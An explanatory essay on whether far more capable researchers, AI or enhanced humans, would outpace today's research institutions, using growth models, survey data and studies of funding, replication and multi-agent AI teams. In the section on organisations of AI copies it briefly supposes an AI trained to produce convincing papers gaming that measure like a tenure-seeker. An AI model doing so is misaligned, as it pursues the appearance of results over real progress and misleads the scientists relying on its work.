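# Would far more capable researchers outperform today's research institutions?

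## What is being compared

Research is the organised search for results that add to what people know or can do, from theorems to vaccines. Universities, companies and public institutes employ human researchers, who still direct almost all of this work. Several kinds of far more capable researcher might one day take their place. An enhanced human is a person whose intellectual ability has been raised by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection. A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. A general AI researcher can do most of the intellectual work of research across fields. The transition is the period in which such researchers take over most research work. Nobody knows whether or when it will happen.

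The differences are easier to see in an example from biology, where researchers want to know what shape a certain human protein folds into and which small molecule would bind to it tightly enough to work as a drug.

A university group would first apply for a grant. Once the money arrived, a doctoral student would use cells to produce the protein, purify it and try to grow crystals of it, perhaps for months. X-ray measurements of the crystals could then reveal the protein's structure, and chemists would make and test candidate molecules. An enhanced human in the same laboratory would probably make better choices about which fragment of the protein to crystallise and which failed attempt to re-examine, but the cells would grow no faster.

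With a set of narrow AI systems, one program would predict the protein's structure, another would propose molecules and a third would rank them, while people chose the protein, passed results between programs and did the laboratory tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already does the first step. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that matching one year of its output by experiment would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research. Nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures by experiment, so the estimate measures the amount of work and is a poor guide to the value of the results. The paper adds that AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments give a more detailed picture of the molecules attached to it, which is what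 a drug designer needs.

A general AI researcher would take on the whole chain, including choosing the protein and designing the tests. It could also run as many copies, each following a different lead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, so the other copies can soon have whatever one copy finds out. Somebody would still have to give the finished drug to patients and wait. That wait is incompressible time, which is time in a project that more or better thinking cannot shorten. All four approaches face some of it.

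### Today's research system in figures

The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is about 12 million researchers, a little more than the ten million that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. The total grew by 4.4% a year over those eight years, a rate that doubles it every 16 years.

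Spending has grown at a similar pace. Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues (2025), in *End of Year Edition*, an analysis for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), put world spending on research and development at $2.87 trillion in 2024, nearly three times the level of 2000 after inflation. That spending rose from 1.48% to about 2% of world output over the same period. China and the United States each account for a little over a quarter of the total. WIPO expects spending of $3.4 trillion in 2026, up 3.6% after inflation, according to ETV Bharat's *India Ranks 38th In Global Innovation Index 2026, Tops South Asia* (2026). The two totals evidently use different price bases, since two years of growth at 3.6% would raise $2.87 trillion only to about $3.1 trillion.

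The growth is also uneven. According to a WIPO economist quoted in The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026), many traditional big spenders, including drug and car makers, were cutting back while money went into AI. Higher spending has also not visibly sped up results. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) reports that technology has recently continued to advance, but at a slower pace.

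### Three ways of being more capable

"More capable" can mean several things, which Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

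One researcher working at ten times normal speed differs from ten researchers at normal speed, even though both put in the same hours of thought. In the summary's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Adding researchers helps when a task divides into independent parts, though coordinating the parts takes time. A long mathematical proof in which each step depends on the previous one is hard to divide.

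The summary also suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. That seems right for pure thinking, though one mind might not try as many different approaches. It is wrong for laboratory work. A mind running at ten times normal speed would still have to wait a week for a crystal to grow, which would feel like ten weeks, while ten people with ten sets of equipment could grow ten crystals in that week. So speed helps most in mathematics and programming, and having more researchers still helps somewhat in experimental fields, provided that equipment increases with their number.

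Quality is harder to measure than speed or numbers. It is unclear what being "ten times" as intelligent would mean, and there may be no number of mediocre physicists who could together match one exceptional one. This matters because the usual models of progress are based on research effort, meaning the total amount of thinking devoted to research, counted in equivalents of today's human researchers. Speed and numbers are fairly easy to convert into that unit, but any conversion rate for quality is an assumption.

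The candidates differ in whether they offer quality, speed, numbers or some combination of these. Enhancement would mainly raise quality, in people who take decades to grow up and can't be copied. Narrow AI systems offer enormous speed and numbers, but only within one task. General AI researchers could in principle have all three, though the label doesn't specify how much of each. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and the median human is not a researcher. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in at most a tenth of the time. Most disagreement about how much AI would speed up science concerns systems between those two levels.

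### What counts as progress

Papers are the easiest research output to count, but their number is a poor measure of progress. A paper adds one to the count whether it reports a new law of nature, repeats a known result or is wrong. Authors can also split one finding across several papers. An AI system that wrote publishable articles at almost no cost could multiply the literature a thousandfold without adding to knowledge.

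In a comment under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader tried counting discoveries instead. Using four lists of significant advances, the reader found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of journals rose by about as much. By that count, the number of important advances per year hardly changed. The analysis was informal, and another reader fairly objected that people who draw up such lists pick the most prominent discoveries of each period and leave out the many layers of work beneath them, so the lists would look much the same even if science had become far more productive. Some of the gap between papers and progress may also come from how institutions reward publication.

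Economists mostly avoid both counts. For single technologies, they use a physical quantity, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. For the whole economy, they use total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital. If a country produces 1% more than last year with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 1%. This measure also misses some of what research achieves. A theorem may take fifty years to affect anything people buy, and a free medicine that saves a million lives barely raises total factor productivity. But the measure allows comparison over long periods, so the models of research and growth rely on it.

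### The idea production function

An idea production function is a formula that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard version from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

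The exponent λ (lambda) measures the "stepping on toes" effect, the loss when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In the early 1950s, several groups were racing to find the structure of DNA. Once James Watson and Francis Crick had found it, further work by their rivals on the same problem added little, and one more group at the start would have brought the answer only slightly sooner. If λ is 1, there is no such loss, and doubling the effort doubles growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, following earlier work. With that value, doubling the effort multiplies growth by 1.7, and a hundred times the effort multiplies it by about thirty.

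The exponent β (beta) measures fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to take more effort as people use up the easier ones. A physicist commenting under *Superintelligence 5* gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which earned a Nobel Prize, consisted of making a flake, laying it on a support, attaching a few wires and measuring how it conducted at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable result required two sheets of graphene with a layer of boron nitride between them, wires in exact positions, the support destroyed afterwards and every surface perfectly smooth. With β at 2.4, the value that goes with a λ of 0.75, doubling the technology level cuts the growth from a given effort to less than a fifth of what it was.

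The evidence for a large β comes chiefly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. In its data on industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known case is computer chips. Transistor density has kept doubling on a regular schedule, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of the work, effective research effort across the whole economy has grown roughly twentyfold since 1930, while the rate of progress has stayed about the same.

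Bloom and colleagues' use of the word "harder" rests on comparing effort with percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This objection is strong for chips. About twenty doublings have multiplied density about a millionfold, so each researcher today adds vastly more transistors than a researcher did in 1971. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. Rewriting the formula for absolute gains changes the exponent on A to 1 − β, which is −1.4 when β is 2.4, so even the absolute gain from a given effort shrinks as technology advances.

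Nor does the finding mean that progress must stop, a misreading that *Draft for comment*, an essay on the paper, attributes to readers from outside academic economics. The formula makes clear why. For growth to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

long-run growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) / β

With effort growing by 4% a year, this comes to 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse take as normal. At that pace technology doubles in about 55 years, and by then the world needs nine times as many researchers to maintain the pace. Progress can therefore continue as long as research effort keeps growing. AI systems could perhaps sustain that growth indefinitely, which a human population that stops growing cannot do.

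The same history yields a β of 2.4 if λ is 0.75 and a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. The historical record gives little help in choosing between these pairs because the ratio of β to λ, which governs long-run growth, is nearly the same in both (3.2 and 3.1). But the choice matters a lot for a sudden jump in effort, since a hundredfold increase would at first raise the growth rate about thirtyfold if λ is 0.75 and a hundredfold if λ is 1. In a 2024 paper cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes is really a decline in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first and later recruits are weaker. Copies of an AI system would not decline in this way, which is a reason to put λ for them nearer to 1. However, the formula leaves out laboratories, clinical trials and delays that can't be shortened, so it probably overstates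 what a large increase in thinking alone would achieve.

### The speed-up and the value of present research

One question is how many times faster a given amount of progress would arrive than at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a century of progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than ten times. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They say the outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the effort each field demands, and that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on.

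The other question is what research done now is worth if the speed-up comes. That depends on the advance, which is the number of years by which the research brings a result forward. Suppose a group starting today would discover the cause of a disease in 2036, and someone else would otherwise find it in 2050. The advance is 14 years. If a transition would produce the same answer in 2038, the advance shrinks to two years, and the same grant achieves a seventh as much. If the transition would produce it in 2034, the project brings nothing forward unless its partial results are useful along the way.

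## How much today's institutions lose through the way they are organised

Research achieves less than it could partly because researchers have limited ability, and partly because of how funders, universities and journals organise their work. An enhanced human who joined a university would still have to write grant applications, wait for decisions and publish papers to get promoted. Such a researcher could avoid those losses only by working outside today's institutions, which researchers of ordinary ability could also do. Gains from better organisation should therefore not count as gains from greater ability.

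### Time spent on paperwork

The best-measured loss is researchers' time. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which brings together US funding agencies and the institutions they fund, regularly surveys the lead scientists on federally funded projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covers 13,453 replies. On average, these scientists spent 42% of their research time for the projects on meeting requirements: 15.4% on writing proposals, 7.6% on reports, 5.7% on administration before the award and 13.6% on administration after it. The remaining 57.7% went to the research itself.

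The share has hardly changed since the first survey, which had 6,081 replies from 23,325 invitations (Rockwell, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*, 2009). Its results closely resembled those of 2012. *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities*, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, gives a figure of 44% for 2018. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) still gives "more than 40 percent". Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* traces that number to a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, probably the 2018 one, so the 2025 report adds little new evidence.

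All these figures are researchers' own estimates, and only about a quarter of those invited replied to the 2005 and 2012 surveys. Researchers who resent paperwork may have been more likely to reply. Some of the time is well spent, since writing a proposal makes researchers plan their work, and reviews of experiments on patients and animals prevent harm. Respondents to the 2012 survey thought that more administrative help would cut the burden from 42% to 31% of their research time, or by roughly four hours a week.

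These numbers give an upper limit on what cutting paperwork could achieve. Time for research would rise by a factor of 1.7 if all paperwork vanished, and by a factor of 1.2 with the help that respondents had in mind. If every researcher in the world got the larger gain, technology would at first advance about 1.5 times as fast, assuming the λ of 0.75 used above for duplicated work. The true figure would be lower, because students and junior staff do much of the laboratory work and have less paperwork than the lead scientists in the survey. A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from changes other than cutting paperwork.

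An institute with its own money could avoid most grant proposals and reports, which would give its lead scientists about 40% more time for research. AI systems that drafted applications within the present system would probably save less time, because applicants compete for grants. Around 10% of applications succeed, according to Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Persuasion. If every applicant can write faster, funders receive more applications for the same money, and each applicant has to submit more to keep the same income.

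### Freedom to choose the problem

Funders also influence what scientists study. Fast Grants, a private programme set up in April 2020 for work on COVID-19, tested quicker and looser funding. Applications took less than half an hour and the first decisions came within 48 hours, whereas the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically needs 200 to 600 days. Over the year it made more than 260 grants from over $50 million. In a later survey of recipients, described in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had gone faster by a few months. The founders more modestly think that most recipients might have found money eventually, and that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

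The survey also asked what recipients would do if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. Of those who replied, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot", 81% said it would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. Only 81 scientists took part, and all had received money from the people who ran the survey. Their answers describe the research they would like to do, which could turn out better or worse than what their funders chose.

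Comparing two American funders gives some evidence of how funding terms affect results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

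Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, examined whether such choices are more common under HHMI's terms. According to MIT News, they tracked the work of 73 scientists, whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. They compared these scientists with 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a selective NIH award. They gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

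Relative to the prize winners, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also had more failures, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The number of their papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment rose by 35%. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well, such failures should have become rarer.

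The comparison can't fully separate the effect of freedom from that of other benefits of the appointment, such as extra money and prestige. A small group can also double its share of the most-cited 1% of papers, but scientists as a whole can't, because that category always contains 1% of papers. So the result doesn't mean that funding scientists worldwide on HHMI's terms would double the number of breakthroughs.

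Longer grants alone might not have the same effect. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a national sample of US academics hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had permanent jobs. Longer and larger grants both reduced their focus on speed, which suggests that scientists hurry partly to secure funding. An AI system has no job to lose, but whoever pays for its computing time might cut it off just as quickly after a failure.

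### Deference and unreliable results

Leading scientists can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Fons-Rosen, 2019) studied the fields of 452 academic life scientists who died at the height of their careers. It found that after such a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. These additional articles drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

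According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the prospect of challenging a star put these outsiders off. The stars don't appear to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. The 8.6% increase is small compared with the other losses, but it covers only one way deference can slow a field. Enhanced humans could make this problem worse, because they would be more intimidating rivals and might dominate a subject for longer.

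Unreliable results waste the time of anyone who builds on them. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were on average about half as large. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, with much larger samples, and confirmed 13. Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 cancer-biology experiments but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Their paper, *Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology*, reports effects that were typically 85% smaller than the original ones. None of the original papers described its methods fully enough for the team to repeat the work without asking the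 authors.

An original result may be right even if a repeat fails, since the conditions may have differed. Scientists also ignore many papers and distrust others, so it doesn't follow that half of research is wasted. Camerer and colleagues also asked researchers to bet on which of the 21 experiments would hold up, and the bets were fairly accurate. Many scientists could evidently recognise a weak result, but readers couldn't see their doubts in the published record. That part of the loss looks organisational, and a more capable researcher who read the same journals would be misled too, though perhaps less often.

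### Could AI slow science down?

If organisation is what holds science back, faster researchers might not help. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2025 essay on their site AI Snake Oil that AI could even slow science down. The yearly number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

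Their explanation has two parts. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so when a field publishes more of them, readers stick to the well-known ones and a new idea is more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward the number of papers, because it is easy to count, and this encourages safe projects that are sure to produce some. AI would make both problems worse by making papers easier to produce. The essay adds that researchers who use AI tools without understanding them make mistakes, and that a wrong theory can survive because its predictions are accurate, as when astronomers predicted the planets' positions very well with a model that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

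Some early evidence supports them. Persuasion reports a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before review) in which the use of language models was associated with 36% to 60% more manuscripts per author. Among papers written with AI help, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern. A study of 41 million papers, discussed in a later section, found that AI helped individual careers while the range of topics narrowed. These are correlations, and neither study measured progress.

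The case for a slowdown is weaker. Several of the essay's measures suggest a constant rate of breakthroughs, which is disappointing given how much research has grown, but not a decline. In one survey, for instance, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the later decades of the twentieth century about as important as those from the earlier decades. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the AlphaFold paper isn't disruptive by another measure, which is based on whether later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors.

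The main disagreement is over why each unit of research effort now yields less. If the cause is fishing out, meaning that the easier problems have already been solved, extra effort still produces progress, but at a worsening rate. If the cause is overproduction, extra effort could produce no progress, or even do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that fishing out explains much of the decline across science as a whole, because new tools and fields keep opening up easier problems.

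Academic overproduction can't explain the steep fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues, cited above, found for computer chips. Chip companies earn money from better chips, and nobody there needs a long publication list to keep a job. Overproduction may still explain part of the decline in university science, where results have no market price, but fishing out must explain much of the decline elsewhere.

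The argument also mostly concerns human scientists who use AI as a tool, and it is human readers whose attention is limited. An AI system could read every new paper in a field, check its statistics, rerun its code and update a summary of what is known, which would ease this bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI could help find errors, and they have worked on tests of whether AI agents can reproduce published papers. They want developers to build more tools for finding errors and fewer that only speed up writing.

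How much AI checking would help depends on the field. In mathematics and computing, an AI system can check a result from the text, the code and the data. In cancer biology, someone has to grow the cells again, and a reviewer can't reconstruct a protocol that nobody wrote down. Institutions would also have to act on what the checks showed. If universities kept promoting people for the number of papers they publish, scientists would have little reason to use AI to check results when they could use it to write another paper.

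### Which stage of research becomes faster

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to make part of this argument precise. It assumes that language models save time, cost almost nothing and add no mistakes, so any bad effects come from scientists' choices alone.

In the model, a researcher first spends a discovery phase of length s finding out how valuable a project is. The researcher then either drops it or develops it. Development includes some required work, such as making figures and formatting the paper, and then as much optional work as the researcher chooses, such as further experiments. Optional work adds value at a diminishing rate. The researcher tries to make the long-run rate of return, r, as high as possible:

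r = average value gained per project / (s + average development time per project)

This rate is also what a month of the researcher's time is worth, since an extra month on one project is a month less for the others. The best policy is to drop projects below a certain value and work on each of the others until another month would add no more than r.

Suppose a project would be worth 100 units if fully developed, and optional work closes the remaining gap at a rate of 25% a month. If r is 5 units a month, the researcher should stop when the gap has shrunk to 20, since a quarter of 20 is 5. That happens after about six and a half months, with the project 80% complete. If r rises to 10, the researcher should stop at a gap of 40, after less than four months, with the project 60% complete.

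The effect of AI then depends on which stage of research it speeds up. If discovery becomes faster, researchers choose more strictly among projects and develop the chosen ones less thoroughly. If required work such as formatting becomes faster, they choose less strictly, so weaker projects also get published, and they again develop each one less thoroughly. Papers become more thorough only if optional work, such as running additional checks, becomes faster.

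Duede and colleagues conclude that saving time on chores won't lead scientists to think more deeply. But their model doesn't predict a slowdown. The rate of return rises in every case, so if a project were worth as much to its author as to everyone else, science would gain even from less thorough papers. Science could be harmed only if these values differ, which is plausible, since a careless paper can earn its author full credit while others deal with its mistakes. The model also assumes that institutions stay fixed and that time is the only scarce resource.

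The equations also imply a result that the paper doesn't discuss. If every stage speeds up by the same factor, the researcher chooses the same projects and develops them just as thoroughly, only sooner. The distortions come from uneven acceleration, so they should be largest with tools that speed up only some stages. They should be smaller with general AI researchers, unless experiments stay slow while the other stages speed up.

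### An organisation of AI copies

General AI researchers could also work in new kinds of organisation. A human laboratory takes years to train a specialist, and much of what they know leaves with them. Copies of one AI system would all have the same skills from the start, and they could keep one shared record of everything they tried, including the failures that human scientists rarely publish. None of them would need a promotion or their name on a paper, so one copy could spend all its time checking the others' work.

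Some old problems could return in other forms. Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, and a system trained to produce convincing papers would have the same incentives as an assistant professor seeking tenure. Copies of the same system also share its mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss about one error in a thousand, whereas three copies with the same blind spot might all miss one in ten. Sharing a record reduces duplicated work, but identical systems given the same problem tend to try the same approach, so duplication might still be a serious problem.

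In experiments with teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, the results depend heavily on the task. Anthropic (2025), in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, reported that a team in which one agent directed several others outperformed a single agent by 90% on the company's internal test of research questions. The team also used far more computation, which may explain some of its advantage.

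*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. Its first version compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. In some teams the agents worked separately, in others they talked to each other, and in others a central agent handed out the work and checked it.

Teams with a central agent did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Agents that talked to each other did 9% better on web search, while central control made almost no difference. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the one before. Messages between agents used up computation that a single agent would have spent on the problem.

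Compared with a single agent, agents that worked separately with nobody checking them multiplied errors about 17 times, and agents under central control about four times. Teams tended to help less, or even do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This suggests better agents may gain less from working in teams, at least on tasks of the same difficulty.

Kim and colleagues tested small teams on four kinds of task, none of them scientific research, so the percentages won't carry over to a laboratory with thousands of copies. The difference between divisible and sequential work probably will carry over, since it affects human groups in the same way.

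## How much more exceptional and enhanced humans could do

Better organisation would help researchers of any ability. The size of the gain from greater ability is harder to establish, because no enhanced human has yet grown up to become a researcher. The closest evidence comes from people who are already exceptional.

### What exceptional people achieve

A small number of scientists write a large share of all papers. By a rule of thumb called Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one paper. For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten.

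Differences in ability needn't be as extreme as differences in output. A researcher has to pick a good problem, solve it and get others to take notice, and weakness at any one of these makes the others less valuable. If the effects of the three skills multiply, someone twice as good as a colleague at each will achieve eight times as much. Early success also brings money, students and better colleagues, which can turn a small lead into a large one. So a count of papers can't show how much of the difference between researchers comes from ability.

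A fairer test needs a measure of ability from before the career began. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six teenagers, who can each score up to 42 points on six hard problems. They followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, and looked up their later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics.

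After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) higher than another would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Scores on the hardest problems were the best predictors.

The differences are much larger for the highest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten top-ranked departments. This ratio is very rough, since only nine contestants, about 0.2%, won a Fields Medal. But it suggests that ability matters more for great discoveries than for routine papers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed Americans with very high childhood test scores since the 1970s, also found that score differences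 within the top 1% predict later achievements such as doctorates and patents.

Unlike research problems, Olympiad problems have known solutions, which contestants have to find within hours and without help. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, a collection of quotations on a forum, includes the mathematician Goro Shimura's remark that serious young mathematicians lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. A poor measure of ability usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so the real effect of ability could be larger than these figures suggest. It could also be smaller, because a teenager who loves mathematics enough to train for years will probably work hard at research too. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of the score reflects innate ability rather than practice.

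Many very able people also never do research. Only 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn one than those from rich countries with the same score, and they had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that closing the gaps between richer and poorer countries would have raised the whole group's publications by 10% and its citations by 17%.

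The potential gain is larger if one includes teenagers who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals. If everyone else had won at the same rate per person, there would have been about four times as many gold medals. That figure is too high because China and India can each send only six contestants, the same as Luxembourg. Even so, finding these teenagers would be a cheap way to get more exceptional researchers and would need no new biology. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang argue that science Olympiads, which have only about 1,000 medallists a year, are also a strong signal of later achievement.

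Exceptional scientists also make the people around them more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines what happened to the co-authors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover. For a star with fifty equally productive co-authors, the loss would equal the output of about three of them. The effect is useful but modest, and outsiders who enter a field after a star's death may offset part of the loss.

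### Why average ability fell as research grew

If exceptional people are scarce, hiring more researchers means hiring weaker ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. An earlier version from 2024 estimated a 49% fall up to 2017. A variant that treats immigrants as a separate group and covers only the years since 1970 gives a fall of 37.6%.

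Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from pay. In their model, people differ in general ability, talent for research and talent for other graduate jobs. Each person decides whether to go to college and then chooses the career that suits them best.

Two facts about pay suggest that the extra researchers were weaker. As research expanded, pay among researchers became more unequal, as one would expect if less able people were joining. Researchers who left for other jobs had also earned less than those who stayed, so the people closest to leaving seem to be below average. Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. Researchers make up a smaller share of graduates than they used to.

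The link between pay and ability is the weak point, because pay can become more unequal for other reasons, such as a larger market that rewards the best inventors more. The estimate depends on the assumptions that the range of ability in the population stayed the same and that the spread of pay widened because of who chose which career. According to the paper's appendix, if pay inequality among researchers had risen by 10% less, the estimated fall in ability would have been about 8% smaller.

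Other evidence supports this. American scientists and engineers in a group surveyed since 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a group surveyed since 1979, while other workers' scores didn't shift in this way. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this may partly reflect experience, because newer inventors have more to learn before they can contribute. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell after the number of doctoral places increased.

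If the estimates are right, research effort has grown much less than the number of researchers. The share of Americans working in research roughly tripled between 1960 and 2017, but researchers' average ability fell by 49%, so effective research effort per worker rose to only about 1.5 times its 1960 level. This improves the outlook for growth. If some of the decline in research productivity comes from weaker recruits, new ideas must be getting harder to find more slowly than it seems, and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of long-run growth is 1.85 times as high as it would otherwise be.

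The same figures give a rough idea of what a moderate enhancement could achieve. If every researcher today were as able as the average researcher of 1960, effective effort would rise by a factor of 2.1. Technology would at first advance about 1.75 times as fast if λ is 0.75, the value used earlier to account for duplicated work, or 2.1 times as fast if no work is duplicated. Recruitment alone probably couldn't achieve this, because there aren't enough such people, so it would take a way to raise ability itself.

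### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the simplest such method. It starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and grow the embryos for several days. A technician then takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A formula called a predictor, derived from the DNA and test results of many people, scores each embryo by adding up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

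The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

The first factor is how far above the average the best of n embryos should be, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The second is the standard deviation of the embryos' genetic potential. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If additive genetic effects account for half of that variance, they contribute 112.5. About half of this, or 56.25, is variance between children of the same parents, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The third is the correlation between the predicted and actual genetic differences among siblings.

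With a perfect predictor, choosing one embryo in ten would therefore add 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points. With an accuracy of 0.3, it would add only 3.5. The table gives the gain in IQ points for other cases under the same assumptions.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Accuracy 1 | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
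| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. A hundred embryos, far more than a couple could normally get, give only 1.6 times the gain of ten. Many embryos also fail to develop after transfer to the womb. If the best of ten fails and the parents use the second best, the gain with a perfect predictor falls from 11.5 points to 7.5.

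Researchers have to measure a predictor's accuracy within families. A predictor based on unrelated people partly picks up differences in upbringing, because parents pass on their genes and also provide the home. Someone whose parents both went to university may have a high genetic score and have grown up in a house full of books. But all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so this part of the predictor's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. A company that quotes its predictor's accuracy in the general population will therefore tend to overstate the gain.

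A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 78 would, more than nine times as many. A rise of 3.5 points would roughly double the number. But these increases apply only to children from selected embryos. If 1% of all children came from such embryos, and their parents were typical of the population, the total number of people above 145 would rise by 8.5% with the 11.5-point gain and by about 1% with the 3.5-point gain.

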